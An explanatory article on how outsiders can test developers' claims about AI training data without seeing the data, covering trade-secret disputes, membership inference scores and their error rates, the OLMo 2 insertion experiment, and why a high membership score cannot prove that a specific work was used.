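# Verifying claims about AI training data without disclosing the data

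## Claims about training data and why the data stay secret

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text, images and other material, known as training data. These data heavily influence what a model can do and whose work it draws on. Developers make public claims about the data, for instance that they licensed a source or removed instructions for making weapons, but they rarely let outsiders check. Training data verification tests such claims while keeping the data hidden, using methods from statistics, cryptography, hardware security and the law of evidence.

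A novelist who suspects that a chatbot was trained on her book must persuade a judge using only her own text and the answers she can get from the public chatbot. The company that built the chatbot holds the only full record of its training data. Large sums can depend on such cases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, settled the authors' suit *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion.

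Safety claims raise a different dispute. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it wrote in the *gpt-oss* model card that it had filtered harmful content out of the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the filtering had done much, because the model did about as well on biology tests as he would have expected without it, including on a virology test where he had hoped for a sharp drop. He still put the chance of a big effect at perhaps 40 percent, which shows how little an outsider could tell. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, adds that the company downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Some material from those datasets therefore stayed in, so OpenAI's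 claim is narrower than a claim to have removed all biology data.

### Parties and claims

The *developer* trained the model and makes or disputes the claim. Cryptographers call this party the prover. The *data owner* says that her work or records were used in the training. The *verifier* is whoever must be convinced, such as a judge, a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a foreign state. Some disputes have no data owner. In the gpt-oss case, nobody is asking for payment for the virology texts, and the people who want an answer are worried about what people could learn from the model.

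An *inclusion claim*, such as the novelist's, holds that certain data went into the training. Developers make such claims too, since a company may want credit for training on safety examples. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) treats overclaiming about such data as cheating that a verifier should be able to catch. An *exclusion claim* holds that certain data did not go in. OpenAI's statement about hazardous biology is partly of this kind, and so is any assurance that a model was not trained on the questions in an exam it later passed. (Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they scored adequately disclosed such overlap between training and test data.) A *completeness claim* holds that a given record lists all the data the developer used.

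Inclusion is the easiest of these claims to show, because one good piece of evidence is enough. If a model recites three pages of an unpublished manuscript, the manuscript was probably in its training data, whatever else the dataset contains.

No single finding can prove that a document was excluded from the training data. When a test for the novelist's book finds nothing, the book may have been absent or the test may have been too weak to detect it, and she cannot tell which from the result alone. Exclusion is even harder to verify when the claim covers a subject instead of a single document. "Hazardous biosecurity knowledge" has no agreed boundary, and the same laboratory technique can appear in different words in a journal article, a student's notes and a forum post.

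A proven completeness claim would settle every exclusion claim, because the verifier could check whether the text was in the record. But to prove completeness, the verifier has to rule out data that she has never heard of. Choi and colleagues ran into this problem. They assumed that the developer hands over its data, code and saved copies of the model, and asked what a cheating developer could still hide. Testing for traces of particular documents could not reveal secretly added data, since the verifier did not know which documents to test. Repeating parts of the training did expose additions, if the verifier happened to repeat the right parts. A small addition in a few places, such as a novel or a file of laboratory protocols, would escape, and the researchers concede that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

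### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers most readily cite competition as their reason for keeping training data secret. The United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021), sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

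Elon Musk's company xAI has argued that facts about its datasets meet both conditions for a trade secret. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sought to block California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and size of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. It argued that a rival who learned the sources would obtain the same data, and that a rival who learned the cleaning methods would see which data xAI thinks most useful. It cited as reasonable measures its confidentiality agreements for all employees, storage in locations known only to those who need access, and permissions that expire when the project ends.

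This is a litigant's account of its own interests, and the first court to weigh it was lukewarm. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his remark that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", along with his complaint that xAI had argued in the abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the particulars: xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. It had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

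Under the federal definition, a trade secret must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it. (Congress substituted this wording for "the public" in 2016.) An auditor or judge who sees the data under a duty of confidentiality doesn't destroy that value, so trade secrecy is a strong argument against publishing a dataset but a much weaker one against letting one trusted person inspect it. The statute also doesn't count reverse engineering as "improper means". A novelist who works out from a chatbot's answers that it learned from her book has not stolen a trade secret, though she may have violated the product's terms of service.

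Privacy is another reason to keep training data secret. A collection scraped from the web contains names, addresses and medical details that people posted online, and a developer that published the collection to prove its honesty would expose them all again. This secrecy protects third parties rather than the developer, so the developer cannot waive it.

A publisher or data broker may also license data on condition that the developer keeps the deal confidential. Wan and colleagues encountered this often enough to write a rule for it. When a contract forbids disclosure, they generally award the company the point if it is clear about the obligation.

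Fear of lawsuits is another reason for secrecy. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing how they train partly for competitive reasons and partly from concern over copyright. She said of safety filtering, "who knows if they do it". The legal motive is hard to separate from the competitive one because a developer behaves the same way whether it is hiding its sources from rivals or from plaintiffs. The distinction still matters because a court may well protect a company from its competitors but has no reason to protect it from a valid claim.

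These reasons don't explain all of the secrecy. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed or how sophisticated its filter was, and expected that a company could share far more "without divulging trade secrets". *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open models, states that none of the companies that report safety filtering describes its method or how much data it removed.

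Companies are disclosing less overall, though how much less is uncertain. Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 questions about their openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from changes to the questions, most of which they replaced or rewrote between the two years, making several stricter. Companies have scored poorly on training data in every edition since the first in 2023, the same team reports on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page. In the earlier editions, the topics companies avoided included copyright, licences and personal information.

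### How a language model is trained

Most of the tests rely on a few facts about training. A program first cuts each document into *tokens*, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, and gives each a number. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Given a sequence of tokens, the computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software takes the documents one *batch* at a time, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a *step*.

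*Loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a document *d* of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a model with weights *W*, it is usually

L(d, W) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p_W(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or in words, the average over all tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training lowers the loss on the documents in the batches, and usually lowers it further than on similar documents that the model never saw. Statistical tests look for that gap.

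Developers also save *checkpoints*, complete copies of the weights at one moment, at intervals during the run. In their main experiment, which was tiny by commercial standards, Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens, for a total of about 8.8 billion. A novel of 100,000 words is perhaps 130,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of one batch. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, and in a run of just one trillion the same novel would be about one part in eight million. The finished weights contain no index of sources, and whatever trace the novel left is mixed in with the traces of everything else.

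After this long first stage, called pretraining, developers usually refine the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. A claim about one stage does not cover the other. OpenAI's statement about biology concerned pretraining.

### How often a test is wrong

A verifier who measures the loss on a disputed document still has to interpret the result. The standard tool is a *hypothesis test*. She assumes that the developer did not use the document, works out which losses would be common under that assumption, and rejects the assumption only if the measured loss would be rare.

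Suppose that an auditor already knows the truth about ten documents and measures the model's loss on each:

| Documents | Loss |
|---|---|
| Five used in training | 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3 |
| Five not used | 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 |

She counts any document with a loss below 2.7 as "used". This rule correctly flags three of the five used documents, so its *true positive rate* (TPR) is 60 percent. It also wrongly flags one of the five unused documents, the one at 2.5, so its *false positive rate* (FPR) is 20 percent. Lowering the cut-off can reduce false positives, but it can also miss more of the used documents. At 2.45, the rule would flag no unused documents and only two of the used ones.

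The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes the test's performance without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen used document as more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen unused one. The documents in the table form 25 pairs of one used and one unused document. The used document has the lower loss in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

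A test with an AUC of 0.72 can be respectable in research but useless in court. With an FPR of 20 percent, a test run on 1,000 books that the developer did not use would wrongly flag about 200 of them as training data. A data owner with an inclusion claim therefore needs a test with a measured and very low FPR. The auditor's stricter cut-off produced no false positives among five unused documents, which is compatible with a true rate of one in ten. To establish a rate of one in a hundred, she would need hundreds of documents that she knows the developer did not use, and these are hard to find when the training data are secret.

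For an exclusion claim, the true positive rate (TPR) matters more. The auditor's first rule missed two of the five documents that were in the data, so a developer's clean result from such a test is weak evidence that a text was absent.

### Where evidence can come from

Evidence from the model's behaviour requires the least from the developer, who does not have to cooperate or disclose the data. Anyone who can query a model can look for signs that it was trained on a text, and anyone who can also see the probabilities behind its answers can calculate its loss on that text directly. This evidence suits inclusion claims and has error rates like those above.

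Records made during training can give a verifier more evidence, if she has grounds to believe them. Because a list of sources that a developer draws up after a complaint may be false, Choi and colleagues propose a full transcript of the training run, including the checkpoints, which the verifier can test for consistency. This lets her see everything, so they assume that she can be trusted with it and leave confidentiality to later work. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe tools meant to reduce this disclosure. One is the commitment, a short cryptographic value that binds the developer to a dataset without revealing it.

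The remaining option is to compel disclosure. A court can order a developer to open its data to the other side's experts under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A legislature can require every developer to publish information about its data, but the required information may lack detail. For example, an illustrator may want to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings. As Popular AI points out, she might learn from the summary California requires where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

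## Membership inference from a model's behaviour

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. In most versions, the verifier calculates a score from the probabilities the model gives to the document's tokens, and classifies the document as training data if the score passes a cut-off. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with public weights, but companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-4o return little more than text.

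The method comes from privacy research. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on genomic privacy in 2008. Reza Shokri and colleagues applied it to machine learning in 2017, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published an influential refinement, the likelihood-ratio attack, in 2022. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because they were concerned that someone could use them to learn whether, say, a patient's record was in a hospital's dataset. A test reliable enough to settle a copyright dispute would also let strangers find out whose personal records a developer used.

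### Scoring a document

The simplest score is the loss, L(d, W). In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed classifying a text as training data if its loss falls below a cut-off. But loss mostly measures how predictable a text is. A standard software licence has a low loss under almost any model, and a page of experimental poetry has a high one, even if the poem was in the training data and the licence wasn't.

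Later scores try to correct for this. Write ℓₜ for log p_W(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to token *t*. *Min-K%*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, ignores the easy tokens and averages only the hardest:

Min-K%(d) = (1/|S|) · Σₜ∈S ℓₜ

Here S is the K percent of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities, and K is often 20. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities, and training on the text would have raised them. For example, in a sentence of ten tokens, eight ordinary words might have log-probabilities that add up to −2, while a surname has −4 and a rare verb −3. The loss is then 9/10, or 0.9, and Min-20% is the average of the two lowest values, (−4 − 3)/2, or −3.5.

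A variant called *Min-K%++* replaces ℓₜ with (ℓₜ − μₜ)/σₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's predictions at that point. A surname then counts as surprising only if it was less probable than the tokens the model would typically produce there. Another common score, the *zlib ratio*, divides the document's total log-probability by its compressed size to adjust for repetitive text being easier to predict.

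A *reference model*, similar to the target but trained without the document, corrects for difficulty more directly:

R(d) = L(d, W_ref) − L(d, W)

This is the *reference ratio*, so called because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. If the reference model gives the ten-token sentence a loss of 1.1, the score is 0.2. The software licence has about the same low loss under both models, so it scores about zero. The correction works only to the extent that the two models differ in little besides whether they were trained on the document. For a commercial model, only the developer has the data to train such a reference model.

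Carlini's likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many comparison models, some trained with the document and some without it. The tester measures the document's loss under each of them, fits one distribution to the losses from models that had the document and another to the rest, and compares how well the two explain the loss under the target:

Λ(d) = p(L(d, W) | used) / p(L(d, W) | not used)

A value above 1 favours use. A cheaper "offline" form needs only models trained without the document.

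When a company's model returns only text, testers have to use cruder evidence. Hallinan and colleagues give the model the opening of a document, sample several continuations, and measure how much of the real continuation these reproduce. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, turn each document into four multiple-choice questions and count the document as training data if the model answers at least two correctly. Their average AUC was high, at 0.873, but they measured it on models they had just trained further on small sets of the documents in question.

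### Why early benchmarks misled

For most models, researchers had no list of used and unused documents on which to measure a score's errors, so Shi and colleagues sorted documents by date. Their WikiMIA benchmark counts Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as used and pages from after the start of 2023 as unused, which is a fair guess for any model trained in between. On this benchmark, the best published attack identified 43.2 percent of the used pages while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the unused ones.

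Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did much better without looking at a model. They extracted the dates in each page, called the page "used" if none was later than 2022, and reached a TPR of 52.3 percent at the same FPR. They then trained a simple classifier on each page's words, ignoring their order, and reached 94.7 percent. The old and new pages differed so much in content that nobody could tell whether a successful attack had detected training or just the age of the text.

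Das and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in all eight benchmarks they examined, including some whose makers had tried to prevent it. One such benchmark compared books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added before and after February 2019, keeping only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the library had changed the format of its prefaces in the meantime, so links that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Using small discrepancies like this one, a blind test found 55.1 percent of the books used in training at an FPR of 1 percent, against 18.8 percent for the best attack. Another benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Although only a month separated them, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", which refers to ICCV, a conference with a submission deadline that month.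 On this benchmark, the blind test only barely beat the best attack (2.7 against 2.5 percent).

These results show only that the benchmarks can't be used to determine whether the attacks detect anything. Hallinan and colleagues knew about the problem and used WikiMIA anyway, because almost no other benchmark exists for closed models whose training data are secret. Their scores for OpenAI's models may therefore partly reflect the age of the texts.

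A publisher could easily make the same mistake in a real dispute. It might compare the scores for its older novels, which it suspects a developer of using, with those for its newest ones, which were published too late to be in the training data. Any gap may only reflect changing fashions in fiction.

### Tests on comparable documents

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary training run already contains a fair comparison. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the documents that come before a given checkpoint and those after it are random samples of the same collection. The model saved at that checkpoint has been trained on only the earlier documents. The approach needs public data, public checkpoints and a known training order, which a few open models offer.

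Wang and colleagues applied it to Pythia, an open model family, at a checkpoint shortly before the training run began to repeat its data. Four blind tests had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the two groups of text were alike. The researchers then ran six published attacks, including plain loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++, on five models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02, but a data owner could do little with one that small.

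None of those six attacks trains reference models, so they may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on random halves of a collection of web pages, so each page was in the training data of about half the models. They used 128 of these as reference models for each LiRA attack. No outsider could afford to train that many for an attack on a commercial model.

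LiRA did better than guessing. When the researchers trained on each page once and used about 20 tokens of data per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the size of the model. Going from 128 to 256 comparison models improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so adding more would hardly have helped. For a model with 140 million weights, 287 of the 1,000 pages that LiRA scored highest were not in the model's training data. A high score also didn't mean that the model could reproduce the page. Of the 713 pages that were in the training data, even the most easily extracted would have taken some 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90 percent confidence.

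Detection improved when Hayes and colleagues departed from normal training practice. Training a small model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Another model, trained with ten passes over its data, reached 0.797. Larger models were easier to test when the amount of data stayed fixed, but not when the data grew along with the model, as it does in practice. The largest model, with about a billion weights, had an AUC of only 0.553. Even that model is far smaller than any commercial model, so extrapolating from these figures in either direction would be rash.

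Both studies concern pretraining. Post-training uses less data and often repeats it, so it should leave clearer traces. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, through three kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate 2.15 million example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers to 170,000 prompts and the training software rewards the good ones. For each stage and each of four subjects, the researchers randomly held back 250 examples and compared them with 250 they had used.

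Averaged over all stages and subjects, the best attack without a reference model was Min-K%++, with an AUC of 0.558. With the checkpoint from just before each stage as the reference, Min-K% reached 0.604. After supervised fine-tuning, Min-K% with a reference had AUCs between 0.765 and 0.848 in the four subjects, but after the other two stages it was close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace because it directly raises the probability of the answer's own tokens.

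Zhang and colleagues also trained the base model on between 20,000 and 1 million examples, always including the ones they later tested. As the dataset grew, the AUC of an attack based on the model's uncertainty fell from 0.927 to 0.517. The *Pop Quiz* figure came from small datasets, so there is good reason to doubt that it would hold for a commercial model. They also compared two sets of examples from different subjects, neither of which they had used in training. An attack based on loss separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.949, only because questions about mathematics differ from general ones in how predictable they are.

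### The OLMo 2 experiment

The most informative test so far repeats part of a real developer's training run. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, trained its OLMo 2 1B model on 4 trillion tokens and then on a further 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. It published the data, the checkpoints and the random seed that fixed the order of the documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced documents at chosen places with their own.

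The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in how predictable they were to the model before the training stage began. A coin flip decided which of the two was added to the training data. The added documents made up 0.135 percent of the stage's training data. AI2's own run provided the *counterfactual*, a twin model that differed only in not being trained on these documents.

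Most of the results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that the original model had never seen, where the chosen member of each pair was added to the training data once. The researchers had searched all of AI2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and removed the documents that overlapped. They scored every document by the reference ratio, using the twin as the reference.

Training on a document raised its score by an average of 0.0221 relative to its partner's, which means that the probability of each token rose by about 2 percent more. The document from the training data had the higher score in 85.4 percent of the pairs. But scores varied widely between documents, and the standard deviation of the difference within pairs, 0.0309, was larger than the mean difference. Without the pairing, the AUC was 0.767. At a cut-off with a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test identified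 186 of the 4,832 documents used in training, or 3.8 percent.

Much of the variation came from what Banaei and colleagues call spillover. Documents they had not inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar ones. About 90 percent of the inserted text consisted of arXiv papers, and the arXiv papers they left out gained 0.0421 per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.0232. An author whose paper scores well against a reference model may therefore have learned only that the developer used other papers in her field.

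Spillover also explains why a single cut-off for all documents works badly. The unused arXiv papers had the highest scores, so they set the bar for everything else. When the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each kind of document, still at an FPR of 1 percent, they caught 16.5 percent of the used documents overall. The rates differed greatly:

| Kind of document (inserted once) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
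|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from AI2's copy | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening sections of arXiv papers | 0.713 | 2.8% |

A further correction divides each document's ratio by its standard error, which is smaller for long documents and for those where the gain varies little from token to token. This *standardized ratio* raised the TPR from 3.8 to 8.8 percent with a single cut-off, and from 16.5 to 31.4 percent with a separate cut-off for each kind of document. To use separate cut-offs, the tester must know what kind of document she has and hold enough similar documents that she knows the developer didn't use. The researchers had specified only the plain ratio in advance, and thought of these refinements after seeing how it performed.

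Testing more of a text strengthens the signal, but for arXiv papers the gains stopped early. Scoring the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587 and scoring the first 4,096 gave 0.726, but the rest of the paper added almost nothing. The length of a work such as a novel may therefore not make up for a weak signal. The signal was also only about a third as strong when the training data contained a paper's LaTeX source, the code from which authors typeset it, and the researchers tested the text of the PDF. A data owner seldom knows which version a developer collected.

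#### Testing a collection

Random variation between documents averages out over many of them, so a collection is much easier to test than a single work. The advantage of a used document over its partner was 0.71 standard deviations. Suppose that the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of a false accusation and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting real use, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*. The usual approximation gives the number of pairs she needs:

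n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs, and Banaei and colleagues confirmed the figure by drawing random sets of 13 from their data. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent error rate and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. If she accepted only a 1 percent chance of a false accusation, the same formula would call for about 20 pairs.

No real tester has the exact twin, so the researchers tried weaker references. One was a second run by AI2 on the same data in a different order, and another was the public checkpoint from before mid-training:

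| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |

A retrained model worked nearly as well as the twin, but it was trained on AI2's exact data mixture, and developers of closed models don't publish theirs. A data owner suing one of those developers would get results closer to those at the bottom of the table.

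The collection test also depends on the pairs being comparable, and a larger collection doesn't fix a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been used in training, and in more than 99.9 percent of trials the test wrongly found that the developer had used the papers. A news agency with thousands of articles could plausibly find good matches for them among its unpublished drafts, if editors had chosen which pieces to publish more or less at random, but the novelist with one book has no such set to draw on.

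#### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repetition made papers much easier to detect. The researchers inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At an FPR of 1 percent, the test detected about 6 percent of papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy and one or two unused papers determined the cut-off. Even so, a widely quoted article, which appears on the web many times, is clearly a better candidate for this kind of test than an obscure one.

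The traces that documents left in the model also weakened as training went on. In the final model, it made little difference whether a document had been inserted early or late. The saved checkpoints showed that text inserted near the start left a strong trace at first, but no more than 21 percent of it survived to the end, while text inserted near the end left a weak trace that mostly survived. The two effects nearly cancelled because developers make the adjustments to the weights progressively smaller over the stage. They might not cancel with a different schedule, and Hayes and colleagues found that pages from later in training were easier to detect.

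Developers release commercial models only after post-training, which could in principle erase the evidence. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full post-training recipe to both their model and the twin, and 89 percent of the average trace remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because post-training changed which documents had the strongest traces. StackExchange posts lost most of their advantage, with their AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745.

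These results come from one model with a billion weights, and the documents were inserted at the end of its training, after it had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Each inserted document began exactly where the training software began a new block of text, which may have made it easier to detect. The experiment covers scores based on token probabilities. A better score might detect more, and combining the ratio with Min-K% already raised the AUC to 0.816.

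### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that a tester does have the exact twin and applies the single cut-off, with a TPR of 3.8 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. What a positive result means still depends on how many of the candidate documents the developer used. If that share is π, the chance that a flagged document really was in the training data is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If the developer used half of 10,000 candidate documents, the test flags 190 of the 5,000 used documents and 50 of the 5,000 unused ones, so 79 percent of the flags are correct. If the developer used only a tenth, the test flags 38 used documents and 90 unused ones, so about 30 percent of the flags are correct. If the developer used 0.2 percent, more than 99 percent of the flags are wrong.

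The share of candidate documents that the developer used is usually unknown, and the parties will disagree about it. A novelist whose book is on a pirate site that the developer is known to have copied can argue that the share is high. Someone who tests everything she has ever written, just in case, should assume a lower one. The share matters less when the test is better. With a TPR of 52 percent, as for StackExchange posts, 85 percent of flagged documents would be ones the developer used, even if it used only a tenth of the candidates. Repeating the test on the same document adds little, since the same model gives the same text the same score.

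To assess an exclusion claim, a verifier needs the probability that a document was in the data even though the test did *not* flag it. With half of the 10,000 candidates used, the test does not flag 4,810 used documents and 4,950 unused ones. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the probability of use from 50 percent to 49. For papers that would have appeared eight times in the data, with a TPR of 79 percent, it would lower the probability to about 18 percent.

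## Why a high membership score does not prove use

Banaei and colleagues could measure their false positive rate because they had an exact twin of their model. The novelist cannot get one for a commercial chatbot. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference therefore cannot prove use. Nobody outside the company can find out how often even a good test would wrongly indicate that the company trained on a text.

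### An error rate that outsiders cannot measure

To make the argument precise, Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected a dataset containing the document *d* and then flips a coin. On heads it trains on everything, and on tails it removes *d* and trains on the rest. The test calculates a score *T* from the finished weights *W* and the document, and says "used" if the score falls in some range *S*. Its false positive rate is then

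FPR = Pr[ T(W, d) ∈ S | the developer removed d before training ]

The document stays fixed, and the probability covers all the models the developer might have trained without it. To estimate this rate by experiment, the novelist would have to train many models like the company's, all without her book, and count how often the test result is "used". She doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and she couldn't afford even one training run.

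Counting the test's mistakes on other texts that the developer did not use may not show how often it would be wrong about her novel, because the test may behave differently on those texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an invented example. Suppose that models trained without the novel have a loss of 0 on it half the time, through some accident of training, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unused text is 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would make no mistakes on a thousand other texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero, but for the novel the rate is 50 percent. Real cases are less extreme, but the spillover in the OLMo 2 experiment had a similar effect, raising the scores of unused arXiv papers far more than those of other unused documents.

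### Three substitutes

Most researchers estimate the error rate on texts written after the model's *cutoff*, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. Blind tests, which don't use the model, can often distinguish these texts from older ones. Zhang, Das and colleagues add that a better attack would not help, because the comparison itself is flawed and would affect any score.

Other researchers choose unused texts that closely resemble the disputed ones, as in the comparison of scientific papers from February and March 2023. This reduces the effect of age, but it gives an error rate only for texts published shortly before the cutoff. The novelist's book from 2015 has no unused counterpart of similar age. Recent texts are also poor candidates for detection, because the developer may have last copied a newspaper's website a year before its official cutoff, and the texts that models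 memorize best have usually had years to spread across the web. The cutoff itself is unreliable too, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data are more recent than the official date.

The third substitute is the owner's unpublished drafts. If an author chose at random which of 100 versions of a chapter to publish, the published version would have a 1 percent chance of having the lowest loss under a model unaffected by her choice. No one would need to train another model to know that. But authors publish the version they have finished, and polished prose may be more predictable to a model than a rough draft, whether or not the developer trained on it.

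Even a random choice would not be enough, because publishing a work changes other pages that the developer may collect. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name from a list and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne", which they found to be about as common in Britain as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data and trains a model on the rest. The model will still give the real text a lower loss than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the remaining data include encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To find the actual false positive rate, someone would have to rewrite all of those pages around Leo Osborne and train the model again.

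This objection is strongest for famous works, which other pages often quote and review. If nobody reviewed or quoted a novel, little of it appears on other pages, so the effect should be small, although its author would struggle to show how small. The strength of the objection also depends on the claim being tested. If the author says that the developer copied her book from a pirate site, training on pages that quote the book could innocently explain a high score. If a regulator wants to know whether a model learned a dangerous laboratory procedure from any source, a close paraphrase is as worrying as the original. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that standard tests do not distinguish training on a particular record from training on others like it, so a positive score cannot prove a claim about one copyrighted or licensed work.

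### Dataset inference

The idea of using drafts comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, who accept that membership tests on single texts are close to guessing and propose testing a whole collection instead. The author gives an arbiter, such as a court's expert, a set of published texts and a comparable set that she has kept private. The arbiter needs access to the model's losses and proceeds as follows:

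1. Divide each set into two parts and calculate 52 membership scores for every text in the first parts.
2. Fit a linear regression that separates the published texts from the private ones. This gives most weight to the scores that work best on this kind of writing.
3. Apply the same weights to the second parts and use a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the published texts look more like training data.

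The result is a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets were really the same on average. If the p-value is below 0.1, Maini and colleagues conclude that the developer used the published texts.

Pooling makes even a small difference between the sets detectable. If the average scores of the two sets differ by δ standard deviations and each set has *n* texts, the test statistic is about

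t ≈ δ · √(n/2)

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the mean scores of two sets gives an AUC of about 0.53, which is nearly useless for judging a single text. With 100 texts in each set, *t* is 0.7 and the p-value is about 0.24. With 1,000 in each, *t* is 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.01.

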